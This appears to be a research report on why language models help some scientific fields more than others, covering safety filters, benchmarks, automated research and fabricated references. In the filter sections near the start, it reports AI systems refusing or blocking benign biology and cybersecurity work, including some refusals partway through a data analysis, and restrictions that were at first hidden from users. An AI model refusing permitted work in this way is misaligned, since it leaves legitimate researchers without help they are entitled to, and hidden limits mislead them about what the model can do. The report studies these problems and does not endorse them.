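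The lower score reflects restricted service and doesn't measure what Fable 5 had learned, because the filter stopped flagged questions before the model received them. Anthropic offers the same underlying model with fewer restrictions to approved organisations, under the name Claude Mythos. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.1 designed proteins to bind to 12 targets and that nearly half of the designs worked, compared with the usual 10–15%. A biologist who asks Fable 5.1 for the same help gets an answer from a different model.

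An average can almost completely hide a restriction on particular fields. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the restriction affects less than 5% of sessions. On Vals AI's overall index, counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's score only from 75.14% to 74.92%. Yet Vals AI found that the model refused nearly all questions on biology and cybersecurity.

*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Fable 5 can outperform experts on some complex biological tasks and could substantially help someone develop a biological weapon. Harmless and dangerous research can also look alike. For instance, making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic therefore blocked almost all biology queries at launch, knowing this would frustrate legitimate users. It argues that the alternative was to delay the model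 for everyone by weeks or months while the company improved the filters.

Later changes have helped students and patients more than professional biologists:

- In August 2026, Anthropic retrained the biology filter and reported about 85% fewer diversions in biology. Questions about symptoms, lab results and coursework now mostly reach Fable 5, but virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model.
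- In September, Fable 5.1 brought about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity filters in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Users can ask it to find software vulnerabilities but not to write programs that exploit them.
- In November, Fable 5.2 kept strong safeguards in both areas. Anthropic had recently expanded the programmes through which biomedical and cybersecurity organisations can apply for Mythos.

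Anthropic's August change narrowed the gap without replacing the model, which is good evidence that the filters caused it. The remaining restrictions still affect results. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that other models helped with 195 of 262 tasks on the SRE Bench test, and that the score fell from 22.90% to 10.69% when those tasks were counted as failures. LatchBio, which makes software for biologists, found that Fable 5.1 still refused some benign tasks, often after it had begun to analyse the data.

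A visible restriction is less risky than a hidden one, because the user knows to look elsewhere. Fable 5 also restricted some work on developing advanced language models, at first without telling users. After complaints, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and would make these restrictions visible. Researchers who ran into a hidden restriction could have mistaken a deliberate limit for a lack of ability.

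Restrictions can apply to regions as well as fields. US export controls cut off global access to Fable 5 for a time in mid-2026, and DIGIT, a technology news site, reported that Anthropic was preparing to restore it after the government lifted the controls. Mythos 5.1 was released in September only to a set of US organisations. A virologist in Nairobi could therefore get weaker service than one in Boston, even if both asked the same question in English.

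### Which causes shrink with larger models and more data?

Larger models recall more rare facts. Chen and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-32B gave correct titles for 40.2% of its references, compared with 29.1% for the 14-billion-parameter version. In SciFactCheck, the larger model gave better references in six of seven pairs. Increasing model size should therefore narrow the gaps that come from rarity, but slowly. On Niimi's curve, a paper with twice as many citations scores only 0.06 higher. If mentions in training text have a similar effect, doubling them for every paper would do little for the obscure ones.

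A larger model can't make up for documents missing from its training data. Adding data would help poorly served fields and regions more if it came from sources that developers haven't yet covered. More text from popular websites mostly repeats well-known facts, whereas a digitised archive or a licensed set of engineering journals could supply thousands that weren't in the training data before.

Training models more often reduces the recency problem without requiring larger models. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic was already using as a fallback in early August 2026, has a knowledge cutoff of May 2026, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Even if the delay is short, the most recent papers will still have few mentions.

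Making models larger doesn't clearly remove the harm from specialised training. In SciFactCheck, reference scores fell by about 40% for S1-Base at 8 billion parameters and 38% at 32 billion. For SciLitLLM, they fell by about 15% at 7 billion and 14% at 14 billion. Only SciTulu had a much smaller proportional loss at the larger size.

The effects of reward training depend on what developers reward. If they use most of their additional computing power on problems that a program can check, mathematics and code could pull further ahead of other fields. Better ways to grade open-ended work would extend the gains to more fields. Penalising wrong answers more than abstentions would reduce false answers, even in fields where models' knowledge remained limited.

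Anthropic blocks biology requests because Fable 5 is good at biology, so safety restrictions may tighten as models improve. Unless filters become more precise or access programmes reach more laboratories, virologists and toxicologists could fall further behind other scientists in the help they receive, even as the models get better at their subjects.

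## What happens when research is automated with tools that are uneven across fields?

A small difference in reliability between two fields becomes a large one when a model carries out many steps in a row. An AI agent, a program in which a model plans and acts with little supervision, may search the literature, choose a hypothesis, write the analysis code, interpret the output and draft the paper. An error at any step can make the conclusion wrong.

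### How a small difference grows

Suppose a project has n steps and the model gets each one right with probability r. If the steps are independent, the chance of a project with no errors is rⁿ. If a check catches a share c of the errors and someone corrects them, the chance rises:

- Chance of no remaining error = (1 − (1 − r)(1 − c))ⁿ

The table applies this to two invented fields, one where the model is 98% reliable at each step and one where it is 95% reliable.

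| Steps | 98%, no check | 95%, no check | 98%, half of errors caught | 95%, half of errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 95% | 99% | 97.5% |
| 5 | 90% | 77% | 95% | 88% |
| 20 | 67% | 36% | 82% | 60% |
| 40 | 45% | 13% | 67% | 36% |

If errors go unchecked, a gap in reliability between two fields of 3 percentage points on one step grows to 31 points over 20 steps. Catching half the errors helps about as much as halving the number of steps.

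Real projects differ from this calculation in several ways. Errors often cluster, because a model that misunderstands a field's standard method will misapply it at every step that uses it. For the same average reliability, clustering leaves more projects free of errors but puts more errors in the faulty ones. In the extreme case, a model that is right on 95% of steps would get every step right in 95% of projects, rather than the 36% calculated above, and every step wrong in the rest.

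The calculation also ignores errors that are fixed later. An agent that writes faulty code often sees the program crash and fixes it, so 36% may be too pessimistic for work where errors are easy to notice. A wrong assumption about how a trial recruited its patients is harder to notice because it doesn't cause a crash. Some errors, such as a misspelled co-author's name, are also harmless.

The assumption that checks work equally well in both fields is perhaps the least realistic. If the same model does the work and the checking, it will probably miss more errors in its weaker field. Suppose its checks catch half the errors in the stronger field but only a fifth in the weaker one. Over 20 steps, the chance that a project has no uncaught errors is then 82% in the stronger field and 44% in the weaker one, so checking has widened the gap from 31 percentage points to 38.

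A good independent check can make up for a model's weakness in a field. If a model's error rate is 5% in one field and 2% in another, a check that catches 60% of the errors in the weaker field lowers its rate to 2%, the same as the stronger field's rate without a check. How well researchers in a field can check results may therefore matter more than how accurate models are in that field.

### How fields check their results

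In mathematics, a computer can check that every step of a proof follows logically. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that the proof came with a version for Lean, a program that does this checking.

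With a checker like this, a model's errors waste computing time but don't spread false results. If only one attempt in a hundred is valid, the program rejects the other 99. Mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the conjecture, but this is usually far less work than checking the whole proof. Automatic checks also help train models by reward, so models may improve fastest in the fields where their errors already do the least harm.

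A laboratory check can take months. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a test of whether models can predict experimental results, includes a study of a gel for repairing tendons in rats. The model has to predict how much better the tendons look after eight weeks with a drug in the gel than without it. The original experiment took those eight weeks and about 72 rats. An agent could propose a hundred variations on it in an afternoon, but no laboratory could test them all.

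Other questions can't be settled by an experiment, so specialists have to judge the answers. In *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026), climate scientists wrote an assessment with an AI assistant. In a survey afterwards, all of them said the assistant had at least doubled their speed, but 69% trusted it only partly and the rest not at all. They wrote most of the final report's content themselves. The time saved depended on having experts who could correct the assistant's errors and add what it left out.

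Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), which draws on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, calls the validation of AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and science funders. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) is more optimistic. It argues that even where experiments remain the slow step, AI can compare new hypotheses with earlier results on a scale no person could match, and so improve the design of the next experiment. That would help most if models could predict which experiments are worth running.

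### Predicting experiments

Sehwag and colleagues asked 15 models, without web search, to predict the results of experiments published after March 2025 from descriptions of the set-up and measurements. Half of the 405 questions were in biology and a quarter each were in chemistry and physics. The models' accuracy ranged from about 14% to 26%, and specialists who answered the same questions scored 20%. Guessing on the multiple-choice questions alone would have scored about 10%.

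| | Chemistry | Biology | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 26.1% | 24.5% | 26.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7% | 25.1% | 26.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23.9% | 22.7% | 21.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 19.0% | 20.7% | 22.0% |
| Human specialists | 8.8% | 23.2% | 26.0% |

Chemistry had the lowest average accuracy, but not for every model. Chemistry and physics each had only about 100 questions, so these figures are uncertain by about 8 points either way. Even the 11-point gap between Claude Opus 4.5's scores in the two fields could be due to chance.

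The specialists' gap of 17 points is unlikely to be due to chance, which suggests that the chemistry questions were harder. Compared with people, the models may even be best at chemistry, since Gemini 3 Pro beat the specialists by 17 points there and was about level with them in biology and physics. However, some of the specialists were working outside their speciality. The researchers counted backgrounds in zoology and in digital technology in education as matches for organic chemistry, so practising organic chemists might have scored higher.

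Models and specialists differed most in how well their ratings matched their accuracy. Both rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict each result without running the experiment. The specialists were right about 5% of the time on questions they rated 1 and about 80% of the time on those they rated 5. The models were right about 20% of the time at every rating.

A laboratory could use the specialists' ratings, but not the models' ratings, to decide which experiments to skip. However, the models did better on the questions that specialists considered predictable, so a specialist could choose which questions to give to a model. This would work only in fields where specialists are available.

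The models' confidence was also a poor guide to which fields they were weak in. Claude Opus 4.5 was right far less often in chemistry than in physics, but its average confidence was only slightly lower, at 3.2 out of 5 compared with 3.5. Qwen 3 235B, an open model from Alibaba, had an average confidence of 4.7 but got 17% of all the questions right.

In automated projects, a model often has to gather its own background information, and this added step can make the outcome worse. Accuracy rose by about 3 points on average when specialists supplied relevant facts from earlier research, but it usually fell when the models wrote their own background notes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 22.6% with no background, 26.9% with the specialists' notes and 19.2% with its own.

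The models tested all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may predict better. But better prediction doesn't guarantee better calibration, as Khaitan and colleagues' test on open conjectures showed.

### Judging which research is worthwhile

An automated system also has to decide which ideas deserve money and laboratory time. Models seem better at reading research than judging it. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), scientists checked summaries and hypotheses extracted from their own papers. 0.3% called the account of their paper's context and puzzle a hallucination, and 1.4% said the same of the hypotheses.

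*The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models' judgements of papers across six fields. The models scored 50 papers from each field on seven qualities, including novelty, breadth and citations. The answer key was an index calculated from publication data. In the main test, the models could use nine tools to look up facts such as a paper's citation count, journal and authors.

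Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max ranked papers more like the index in physics, where the correlation was 0.78, than in medicine, where it was 0.31. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings, and 0 would mean no relationship. With 50 papers per field, the true values could be roughly 0.63 to 0.87 in physics and 0.03 to 0.54 in medicine, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The table shows a different measure, a score out of 100 for how close the model's ratings came to the index.

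| Field | Qwen 3.8 Max | Claude Fable 5 | Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 70.4 | 66.9 | 15.8 |
| Finance | 55.0 | 48.5 | 58.6 |
| Mathematics | 52.7 | 51.4 | 51.6 |
| Medicine | 47.8 | 42.7 | 49.8 |
| Chemistry | 41.7 | 38.2 | 43.6 |
| Biology | 42.5 | 37.0 | 40.3 |

The three models have similar relative strengths across most fields, but physics is the best field for two of them and by far the worst for Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro. Gao and colleagues attribute Doubao's low physics score to its training data, but they dismiss Claude Opus 4.8's physics score of only 6.3 as a faulty run with the tools. They don't explain why the two low scores should have different causes, and either explanation could fit both.

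It is doubtful that the test measures judgement at all. Citations and journal prestige make up 45% of the index, and the tools let a model look up evidence on both, but a new idea has no citations to look up. The models' scores on the three qualities closest to originality barely correlated with the index in any version of the test. The physics lead may also come from the tools, which used a specialised database for physics and a general one for the other fields.

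The weights in the index come from a set of quantum physics papers, and applying them to medicine assumes that researchers in both fields value the same things. *TastyBench* tested whether models could predict how quickly AI papers gain citations and found that they did poorly, but it also suggests that citations may be a flawed measure of good research.

Asking experts avoids the problem with citations, but experts disagree with each other. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked ten researchers to rate 135 proposals for AI safety research, all written by Claude Opus 4.6. At first, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. After discussing the proposals in pairs, they agreed on 68% of the judgements they felt strongly confident about.

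The final test uses 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was confident and scored the two at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Other researchers agreed with these choices an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, the most of any model, and most others were close to 50%. Each model's figure has an uncertainty of about plus or minus 10 points, so even Fable 5 was only narrowly better than chance.

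The errors had identifiable causes. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 points. Models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs with different questions, which implies it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18. This may be fairly easy to fix, because removing the question improved the models' results on those pairs by 17 points.

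Newer models have not done better so far. In November 2026 Sarah Wang repeated the test and reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* that two other new models also scored near chance. The test may underestimate both people and models. A comment on the *TASTE* post on the discussion site LessWrong points out that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that Fable 5 had no web search.

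The human figure of 77% also applies only to pairs that the team chose for their clear differences. For an ordinary pair of proposals, there may be no agreed answer for a model to learn. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test, built from 1,099 machine-learning proposals, but its answer key also consists of reviewers' opinions. In fields that rely on expert judgement, a model's weakness is therefore hard to measure as well as to correct.

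### Does effort drift towards well-served fields?

If models help more in some fields than in others, researchers and money may move towards those fields. Innovation Growth Lab's *AI and science are colliding* describes a concern that AI will draw scientists to "AI-shaped" problems at the expense of others. This is plausible, but the evidence supports only parts of it.

The largest study is *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, which Hao, Xu and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2026. They analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences and estimated that adopting AI reduces the range of topics studied by 4.63% and scientists' engagement with one another's work by 22%. Research that used AI was concentrated in areas with the most data.

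These results cover several eras of AI, most of them before language models. They show that research using AI tools covers a narrower range of topics, but they don't show that scientists leave fields where language models are less accurate. A field with plenty of data would attract AI methods even if language models were equally accurate in every field.

*AI in Science: Early Insights*, a September 2026 survey by Codreanu and colleagues, reports that 637 scientists in the United States and the United Kingdom saved an average of nearly seven hours a week with AI. About 41% said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said that it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI speeds up some stages of research, the bottleneck moves to later ones such as testing and checking. This shift may help predict which fields will gain most.

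Suppose a project takes ten months in each of two fields, and AI cuts the time for reading, analysis and writing by three-quarters but doesn't speed up checking.

| | Laboratory field | Computational field |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, analysis and writing | 4 months, cut to 1 | 9 months, cut to 2.25 |
| Checking | 6 months | 1 month |
| New total | 7 months | 3.25 months |
| Projects completed in the same time | 1.4 times as many | 3.1 times as many |

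If a model is equally good in a computational field and in one that depends on slow experiments, the computational field gains far more because its ideas can be checked quickly. The experimental field could accumulate untested ideas without producing many more results. If researchers favour fields where they can produce more results, effort should move towards those where models are accurate and checks are quick.

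Career incentives could drive such a shift. Aiken et al. (2026) argue that pressure to publish rewards speed and volume, which makes AI tools attractive regardless of their effect on rigour. They cite a survey in which the share of researchers using AI at work rose from 37% in 2024 to 58% in 2025, while only 27% felt adequately trained. A young scientist choosing between two topics might reasonably prefer the one where a model can do more of the work. This is an inference, because neither Codreanu and colleagues' figures nor the survey's adoption rates show that anyone has changed topic.

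Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) observes that the clearest breakthroughs cluster in fields with strong data infrastructure, such as structural biology and materials science. This fits the idea that researchers move to fields where the tools work well, but doesn't prove it, because those fields could be producing more with the same number of people.

AI may also broaden research. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* argues that AI can generate and compare far more candidate theories than people can, for example about gravity or the early universe. This could widen the range of ideas within one field even as fewer people work in others, so it doesn't contradict the *Nature* study.

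Evidence about individual scientists is limited. In *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment*, 31% of the climate scientists agreed that the AI's draft had anchored their thinking, 23% disagreed and 46% were neutral. Judging by the percentages, there were probably only 13 respondents, in which case just one more person agreed than disagreed.

Innovation Growth Lab (2025) concluded that robust evidence of AI's effects on science as a whole was limited, and robust evidence on drift between fields is still limited. A good way to test for drift would be to take subfields that had grown at similar rates, identify those where a new model was much better than earlier ones, and check whether papers, grants and doctoral students shifted towards them. Researchers would have to allow for funders' own decisions. For example, Renaissance Philanthropy's *Charting AI's Role in Scientific Discovery* (2026), a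 study of where AI does and doesn't help science, is meant to guide major funders. They could use it to put more money into well-served fields or to build up data in neglected ones.

### Could published errors make later models worse?

Automation could also add language models' errors to the training text of later models. A model generates a false claim, a researcher publishes it, a developer collects the paper for training, and the next model reproduces the claim. This loop is a hypothesis, and the evidence is stronger for some steps than for others.

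False material does reach print. Topaz and colleagues found fabricated references in published papers. Models can also learn false statements, as Davidson and colleagues showed with invented facts, but the researchers deliberately repeated those facts in training. An error that appears only once would probably have little effect, because models learn little from what they rarely see, which is also why they recall rarely mentioned papers so poorly.

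The loop should be most dangerous where correct text is scarce. Suppose five papers repeat a false melting point. A model will almost certainly learn the correct value if 5,000 sources give it, but may learn either value if only five do. Each error would then be more likely to mislead a model in small fields and regional literatures, although these might also publish fewer errors.

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained each generation of a model on text from the one before, and rare content disappeared first. Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that adding the new text to the original human text, instead of replacing the human text, can prevent this decline. Developers' actual training data is closer to the second case. Neither experiment tested whether a few specific errors survive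 in a field with little text.

Researchers could test directly whether AI errors in published papers are passed on to later models, using open models whose training text is searchable. They would collect false claims that AI introduced into published papers, count how often each appears in the training text, and ask models trained before and after publication about them. If the later models repeated the errors more often, and did so mainly in fields with little training text, this would show that the errors are feeding back into models and widening the gaps between fields.

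## Who bears the cost of the errors?

Most of the harm from models' errors probably falls on junior researchers, journal editors and people who rely on published research. Audits provide much better evidence of who publishes these errors than of whom they harm. The best evidence concerns fabricated references, which auditors can search for in millions of papers. False claims and faulty analyses may do more damage but are much harder to count.

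### From error to harm

A model's error does harm only if a researcher uses the model, fails to catch the error and passes it on. For references, the expected harm in a field is the product of four quantities:

- uptake, counted here as the share of the field's references that authors take from a model
- the model's fabrication rate in that field
- the share of fabricated references that escape checking
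- the damage that each of these does in a finished paper

Multiplying the first three gives the fabricated share of all references in finished papers. The table compares two invented fields.

| | Field A | Field B |
|---|---|---|
| References that authors take from a model | 40% | 5% |
| Share of those that are fabricated | 27% | 50% |
| Share of fabricated references that escape checking | 10% | 10% |
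| Fabricated share of all references in papers | 1.08% | 0.25% |

The model is almost twice as unreliable in field B, but papers in field A contain more than four times as many fabricated references. The total damage is greater in field B only if each fabricated reference does over four times as much damage there as in field A.

This may explain an apparent contradiction. The two fabrication rates are close to the lowest and highest that Naser measured across four fields. The lowest was for language processing and AI, and the highest was for structural engineering. Yet computer science is among the fields with the most fabricated references in actual papers.

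### Fabricated references in papers

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references from 2.5 million papers dating from 2020 onwards. They searched for each title in Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex and, as a last resort, Google Scholar. The share of untraceable titles was fairly stable until ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Because some real works are missing from all three databases, the team counted only the later increase as fabricated. For example, if 0.3% of titles were untraceable before 2023 and 0.7% are now, the estimated share of fabricated references is 0.4%.

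| Collection | Main contents | Estimated fabricated share, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Preprints in physics, mathematics and computer science | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Preprints in biology | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Preprints in social science, law and the humanities | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | Journal articles in biomedicine | 0.27% | 8,140 |

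Extending the trend to the end of 2025 gives 146,932 fabricated references for the year. SSRN has by far the highest rate, but PubMed Central accounts for almost two-thirds of the August total because it is so much larger. The SSRN rate is also the least certain, because 767 fabricated references at a rate of 1.91% implies that only about 40,000 SSRN references were available to check that month, far fewer than in an average month of the study.

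In a manual check described in the *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*, eight students searched the internet for 100 untraceable references from each of the four collections. The share that turned out not to exist was consistent with the estimate for each collection.

Rates of fabricated references were much higher in the social sciences and computer science than in other fields, and researchers in both use language models heavily. Across arXiv subfields, the share of fabricated references rose with the estimated use of AI in writing abstracts (correlation 0.44). This estimate accounts for about a fifth of the variation between subfields. The real influence of AI use could be larger, because AI-written abstracts are only a rough guide to how many references come from a model.

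The computer science papers were preprints and the medical ones had passed peer review, but weaker checking may not explain the difference, since bioRxiv also consists of preprints and had the lowest rate of all. The contradiction is also smaller than it looks, because models invent references far more often in some subfields of computer science than in language processing.

Even so, the problem is growing quickly in language processing itself. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 papers with at least one fabricated reference at three leading conferences in the field in 2024 and 2025, half of them at EMNLP 2025, the most recent. Naddaf and Quill (2026), in the *Nature* feature *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, report that the share of papers affected rose from about 0.3% in 2024 to 2.6% in 2025. In the neighbouring field of computing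 education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports that confirmed cases at the main conference rose from 3 in the 2025 proceedings to 17 in 2026.

### Why two audits of PubMed Central disagree

In *Fabricated citations*, a letter in *The Lancet*, Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) identified 4,046 fabricated references in about 2.5 million PubMed Central papers from January 2023 to February 2026. Zhao and colleagues estimate twice as many for August 2025 alone. The trend Topaz and colleagues found is just as steep, though. The share of papers with a fabricated reference rose from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025, and to one in 277 by early 2026.

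In the last quarter of 2025, Topaz and colleagues found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. They checked an average of 39 references per paper, so about 0.013% of references were fabricated. That is about a twentieth of the 0.27% that Zhao and colleagues estimate.

Most of the difference probably comes from which references each team checked. Topaz and colleagues checked only those with a PubMed identifier, a number that leads to a paper's record in the PubMed database. They compared the record with the reference and, if the two didn't match, searched for the title elsewhere. An invented paper has no record of its own, so the audit could include one only if its reference gave another paper's number. Invented references without a number would be among the 23% of references the audit left out. If about 1% of the omitted references were fabricated, they alone would account for the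 higher estimate.

The two teams also distinguished errors from fabrications differently. One paper cited "Depression and anxiety in young adults with ID", a loose version of a much longer real title, and Topaz and colleagues called this an error. Zhao and colleagues' matching rules would probably treat the title as untraceable. If models reword titles more often than people do, some of the increase since 2022 comes from real papers cited under the wrong titles.

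Topaz and colleagues also filtered their results heavily to avoid false accusations. Reviewers confirmed 91% of a sample of the flagged references, but the team didn't measure how many fabrications the program missed, so their count is best read as a minimum. Zhao and colleagues' estimate is probably closer to the true total.

A third estimate also suggests that the lower count misses many cases. For Naddaf and Quill's feature, *Nature* and Grounded AI, a company that sells reference-checking software, screened more than 4,000 publications from 2025 across all subjects. *Nature* then checked the 100 most suspicious by hand and found that 65 cited at least one work that didn't seem to exist. Those 65 are 1.6% of the sample, about seven times the share that Topaz and colleagues found in biomedicine for the same year. The true share is probably higher, because nobody checked the rest by hand.

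### What moderators and journals catch

Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 submissions that arXiv's moderators had rejected. In August 2025, 2.2% of references in rejected manuscripts were fabricated, about five times the share in accepted ones. Even so, an estimated 78.8% of the fabricated references submitted to arXiv were in manuscripts that moderators accepted. Moderators don't normally audit reference lists, so this figure is weak evidence of how many a deliberate check would catch.

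Journals seem to correct few of the fabricated references in the papers they accept. Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had untraceable references with the versions later published in journals. An estimated 85.3% of the fabricated references remained in the published versions.

This figure excludes papers that journals rejected. Of the 9,245 bioRxiv preprints with an untraceable reference, only 3,992 had been published elsewhere by December 2025. Many of the rest were probably too recent, but journals may have rejected some. Joe Shockman, Grounded AI's chief executive, told *Nature* that its software flags about ten times as many problem references in submissions as in publications. His company has an interest in the result, but both findings could be true if journals mostly stop fabricated references by rejecting whole papers.

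A journal's prestige offers limited protection. In PubMed Central, the top tenth of journals by impact had the lowest rates and the bottom tenth had the highest, but there was no clear pattern among the journals in between. Publishers also seldom retract affected papers. Bove (2026) reports in *AI hallucinations are infiltrating expert work* that 98.4% of those in the *Lancet* audit had not been retracted when Topaz and colleagues checked.

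### Junior researchers

Researchers with few publications are more likely to cite papers that don't exist. Zhao and colleagues compared the last authors on papers with such citations to those on similar papers from the same month and field. In many fields, the last author is the senior member of the team. Before 2023, last authors on the papers with nonexistent citations had published 62.1% fewer papers on arXiv, 62.6% fewer on bioRxiv, 73.2% fewer on SSRN and 27.4% fewer in PubMed Central. The pattern was similar for each paper's most productive author, so the teams as a whole were less experienced. Authors working alone or in small teams also cited nonexistent papers at higher rates.

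Inexperienced researchers find it harder to recognise an invented title, and a small team has fewer people to notice it. But experienced researchers can miss one too. Topaz told Bove that a journal had queried a reference in one of Topaz's own papers, and that an AI tool used to polish the text had inserted a source that didn't exist.

Researchers have measured who makes these errors, but claims about the harm to those people's careers rest on argument alone. Alison Johnston, who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, told *Nature* that authors who submit a fabricated reference are barred from resubmitting the work there. Losing one paper presumably matters more to someone with two publications than to someone with two hundred.

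Most cases look like carelessness rather than fraud. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to a tenth of their references untraceable grew by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half untraceable grew by only 0.1 points. In the *Lancet* audit, 91% of affected papers had one or two fabricated references. Some cases are probably the work of paper mills, businesses that sell fake or low-quality manuscripts. *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), the summary by the University of Minnesota research centre CIDRAP, describes two authors who shared 11 papers in one surgical journal in 2025. Those papers contained 15 fabricated references in total.

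### Reviewers and editors

Editors' extra work is well documented in individual cases, but the audits don't measure the total hours. In January 2026, Johnston checked suspicious references by hand and rejected about a quarter of some 100 submissions because of fabricated ones. For ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, the company GPTZero screened more than 700,000 references and flagged 9,000 for people to check. Checking those at five minutes each would take 750 hours.

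Software doesn't yet remove this burden. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five free tools on 104 references, 33 of which were fabricated or had other problems. RefChecker caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound references. HalluCiteChecker flagged 20 sound references but missed 15 of the 33 with problems.

False alarms are a bigger problem when fabrications are rare. Suppose a journal receives 10,000 references, of which 27 are fabricated, the rate that Zhao and colleagues estimate for PubMed Central. If RefChecker performed as it did in this test, an editor would have to check about 5,000 wrongly flagged references to find 26 fabricated ones. The tools would probably do better on an ordinary batch, because the test used only three documents and two of them were short.

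Some authors will face false suspicion more often than others. *Nature*'s reporters couldn't reach a conclusion on 13 of their 100 most suspicious publications, and some of those 13 cited regional journals in languages other than English. Scholars who work on poorer countries, who get fewer valid references from models, may therefore also have more of their real references wrongly flagged by software. The second problem is an inference, since Badalova and Mayr don't report false alarms by language or region.

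### Scholars whose work goes uncited

Fabricated references tend to name prominent people. Zhao and colleagues looked up the authors named in fabricated references on arXiv and compared them with those named in similar real references. The authors in the fabricated references were 22.2% less likely to match a real researcher in the area. Those who did match had 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations, and they were 7.6% more likely to have a male name.

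Credit for a paper that doesn't exist does little for a scholar. The greater risk to less prominent scholars is that models steer authors towards real papers by already famous researchers. This would fit with GPT-4.1's much better recall of highly cited papers. Zhao and colleagues found that the real references in affected papers also favoured more productive and more cited researchers, although they call this evidence suggestive.

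The comparison matched papers by date, subfield and length of reference list, but not by the authors' experience. Newcomers may favour well-known authors whether or not they use a model. So although the comparison found a skew towards prominent authors, it does not establish that models cause less prominent scholars to lose citations. An experiment could test this by asking the same researchers to write some reference lists with a model and others without one.

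### Patients and other readers

Medical trials cite earlier studies, reviews combine the trials, guidelines cite the reviews, and doctors follow the guidelines. Topaz argued to Bove that a fictional study at the start of this chain weakens everything that depends on it. Jung, Yoo and colleagues (2026) similarly warn in *Citation integrity in the AI era* that fabricated references could distort risk estimates and clinical recommendations.

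CIDRAP reports that the *Lancet* audit found 16.7 fabricated references per 10,000 review articles and 10.6 per 10,000 papers of other types. In one 2025 paper on surgical techniques for diverting urine, 18 of the 30 references checked were invented, and all 18 named real urologists. The audit didn't trace any fabricated reference to a guideline or a treatment, so harm to patients has been argued but not measured.

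The closest measured parallel comes from paper mills. *Citation Contamination by Paper Mill Articles in Systematic Reviews* examined 299 systematic reviews, which are meant to gather all the evidence on a question, and found that 17 of them cited three or more paper-mill articles. The US government cited one of those 17 reviews in a 2023 rule that added uterine cancer to the list of health conditions related to the World Trade Center attacks.

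In a systematic review, a fabricated reference is probably less dangerous than a paper-mill article. Reviewers can copy a paper-mill article's false data into their analysis, but if they look for an invented paper, they will find no data to copy. Fabricated references are a greater risk in ordinary review articles, where readers tend to accept a cited claim without looking up the source.

In law, the errors burden courts and people who can't afford a lawyer. Bove reports that the legal analyst Damien Charlotin has catalogued 1,459 legal decisions involving inaccurate AI-generated content, and that new cases have risen from two or three a month to about five a day. Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, argues in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* that invented citations use up judges' time and put people who represent themselves at a disadvantage.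 It also reports that free and cheap models are probably not getting better at avoiding invented citations.

The best models seem to be improving. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated a 2023 test in which GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of its references. GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely fabricated any, though some other recent models still did. If this gap persists, the people harmed by these errors will increasingly be those who can't pay for the better models, in research as well as in law.

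### Do the benefits to newcomers outweigh the costs?

Inexperienced researchers also have a lot to gain from language models. A model can explain an unfamiliar method to someone who has no senior colleague to ask, and it can turn a rough draft into fluent English for someone who learned the language late. Restricting models to prevent fabricated references could therefore hurt the researchers with the fewest other sources of help.

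Zhao and colleagues' productivity figures are consistent with a large benefit. Relative to similar authors, those who cited fabricated references published 1.93 times as much in 2025 as before 2023 on arXiv, and 3.13 times as much on SSRN. These increases would shrink the gap in output from 62% to about 27% on arXiv, and from 73% to about 16% on SSRN.

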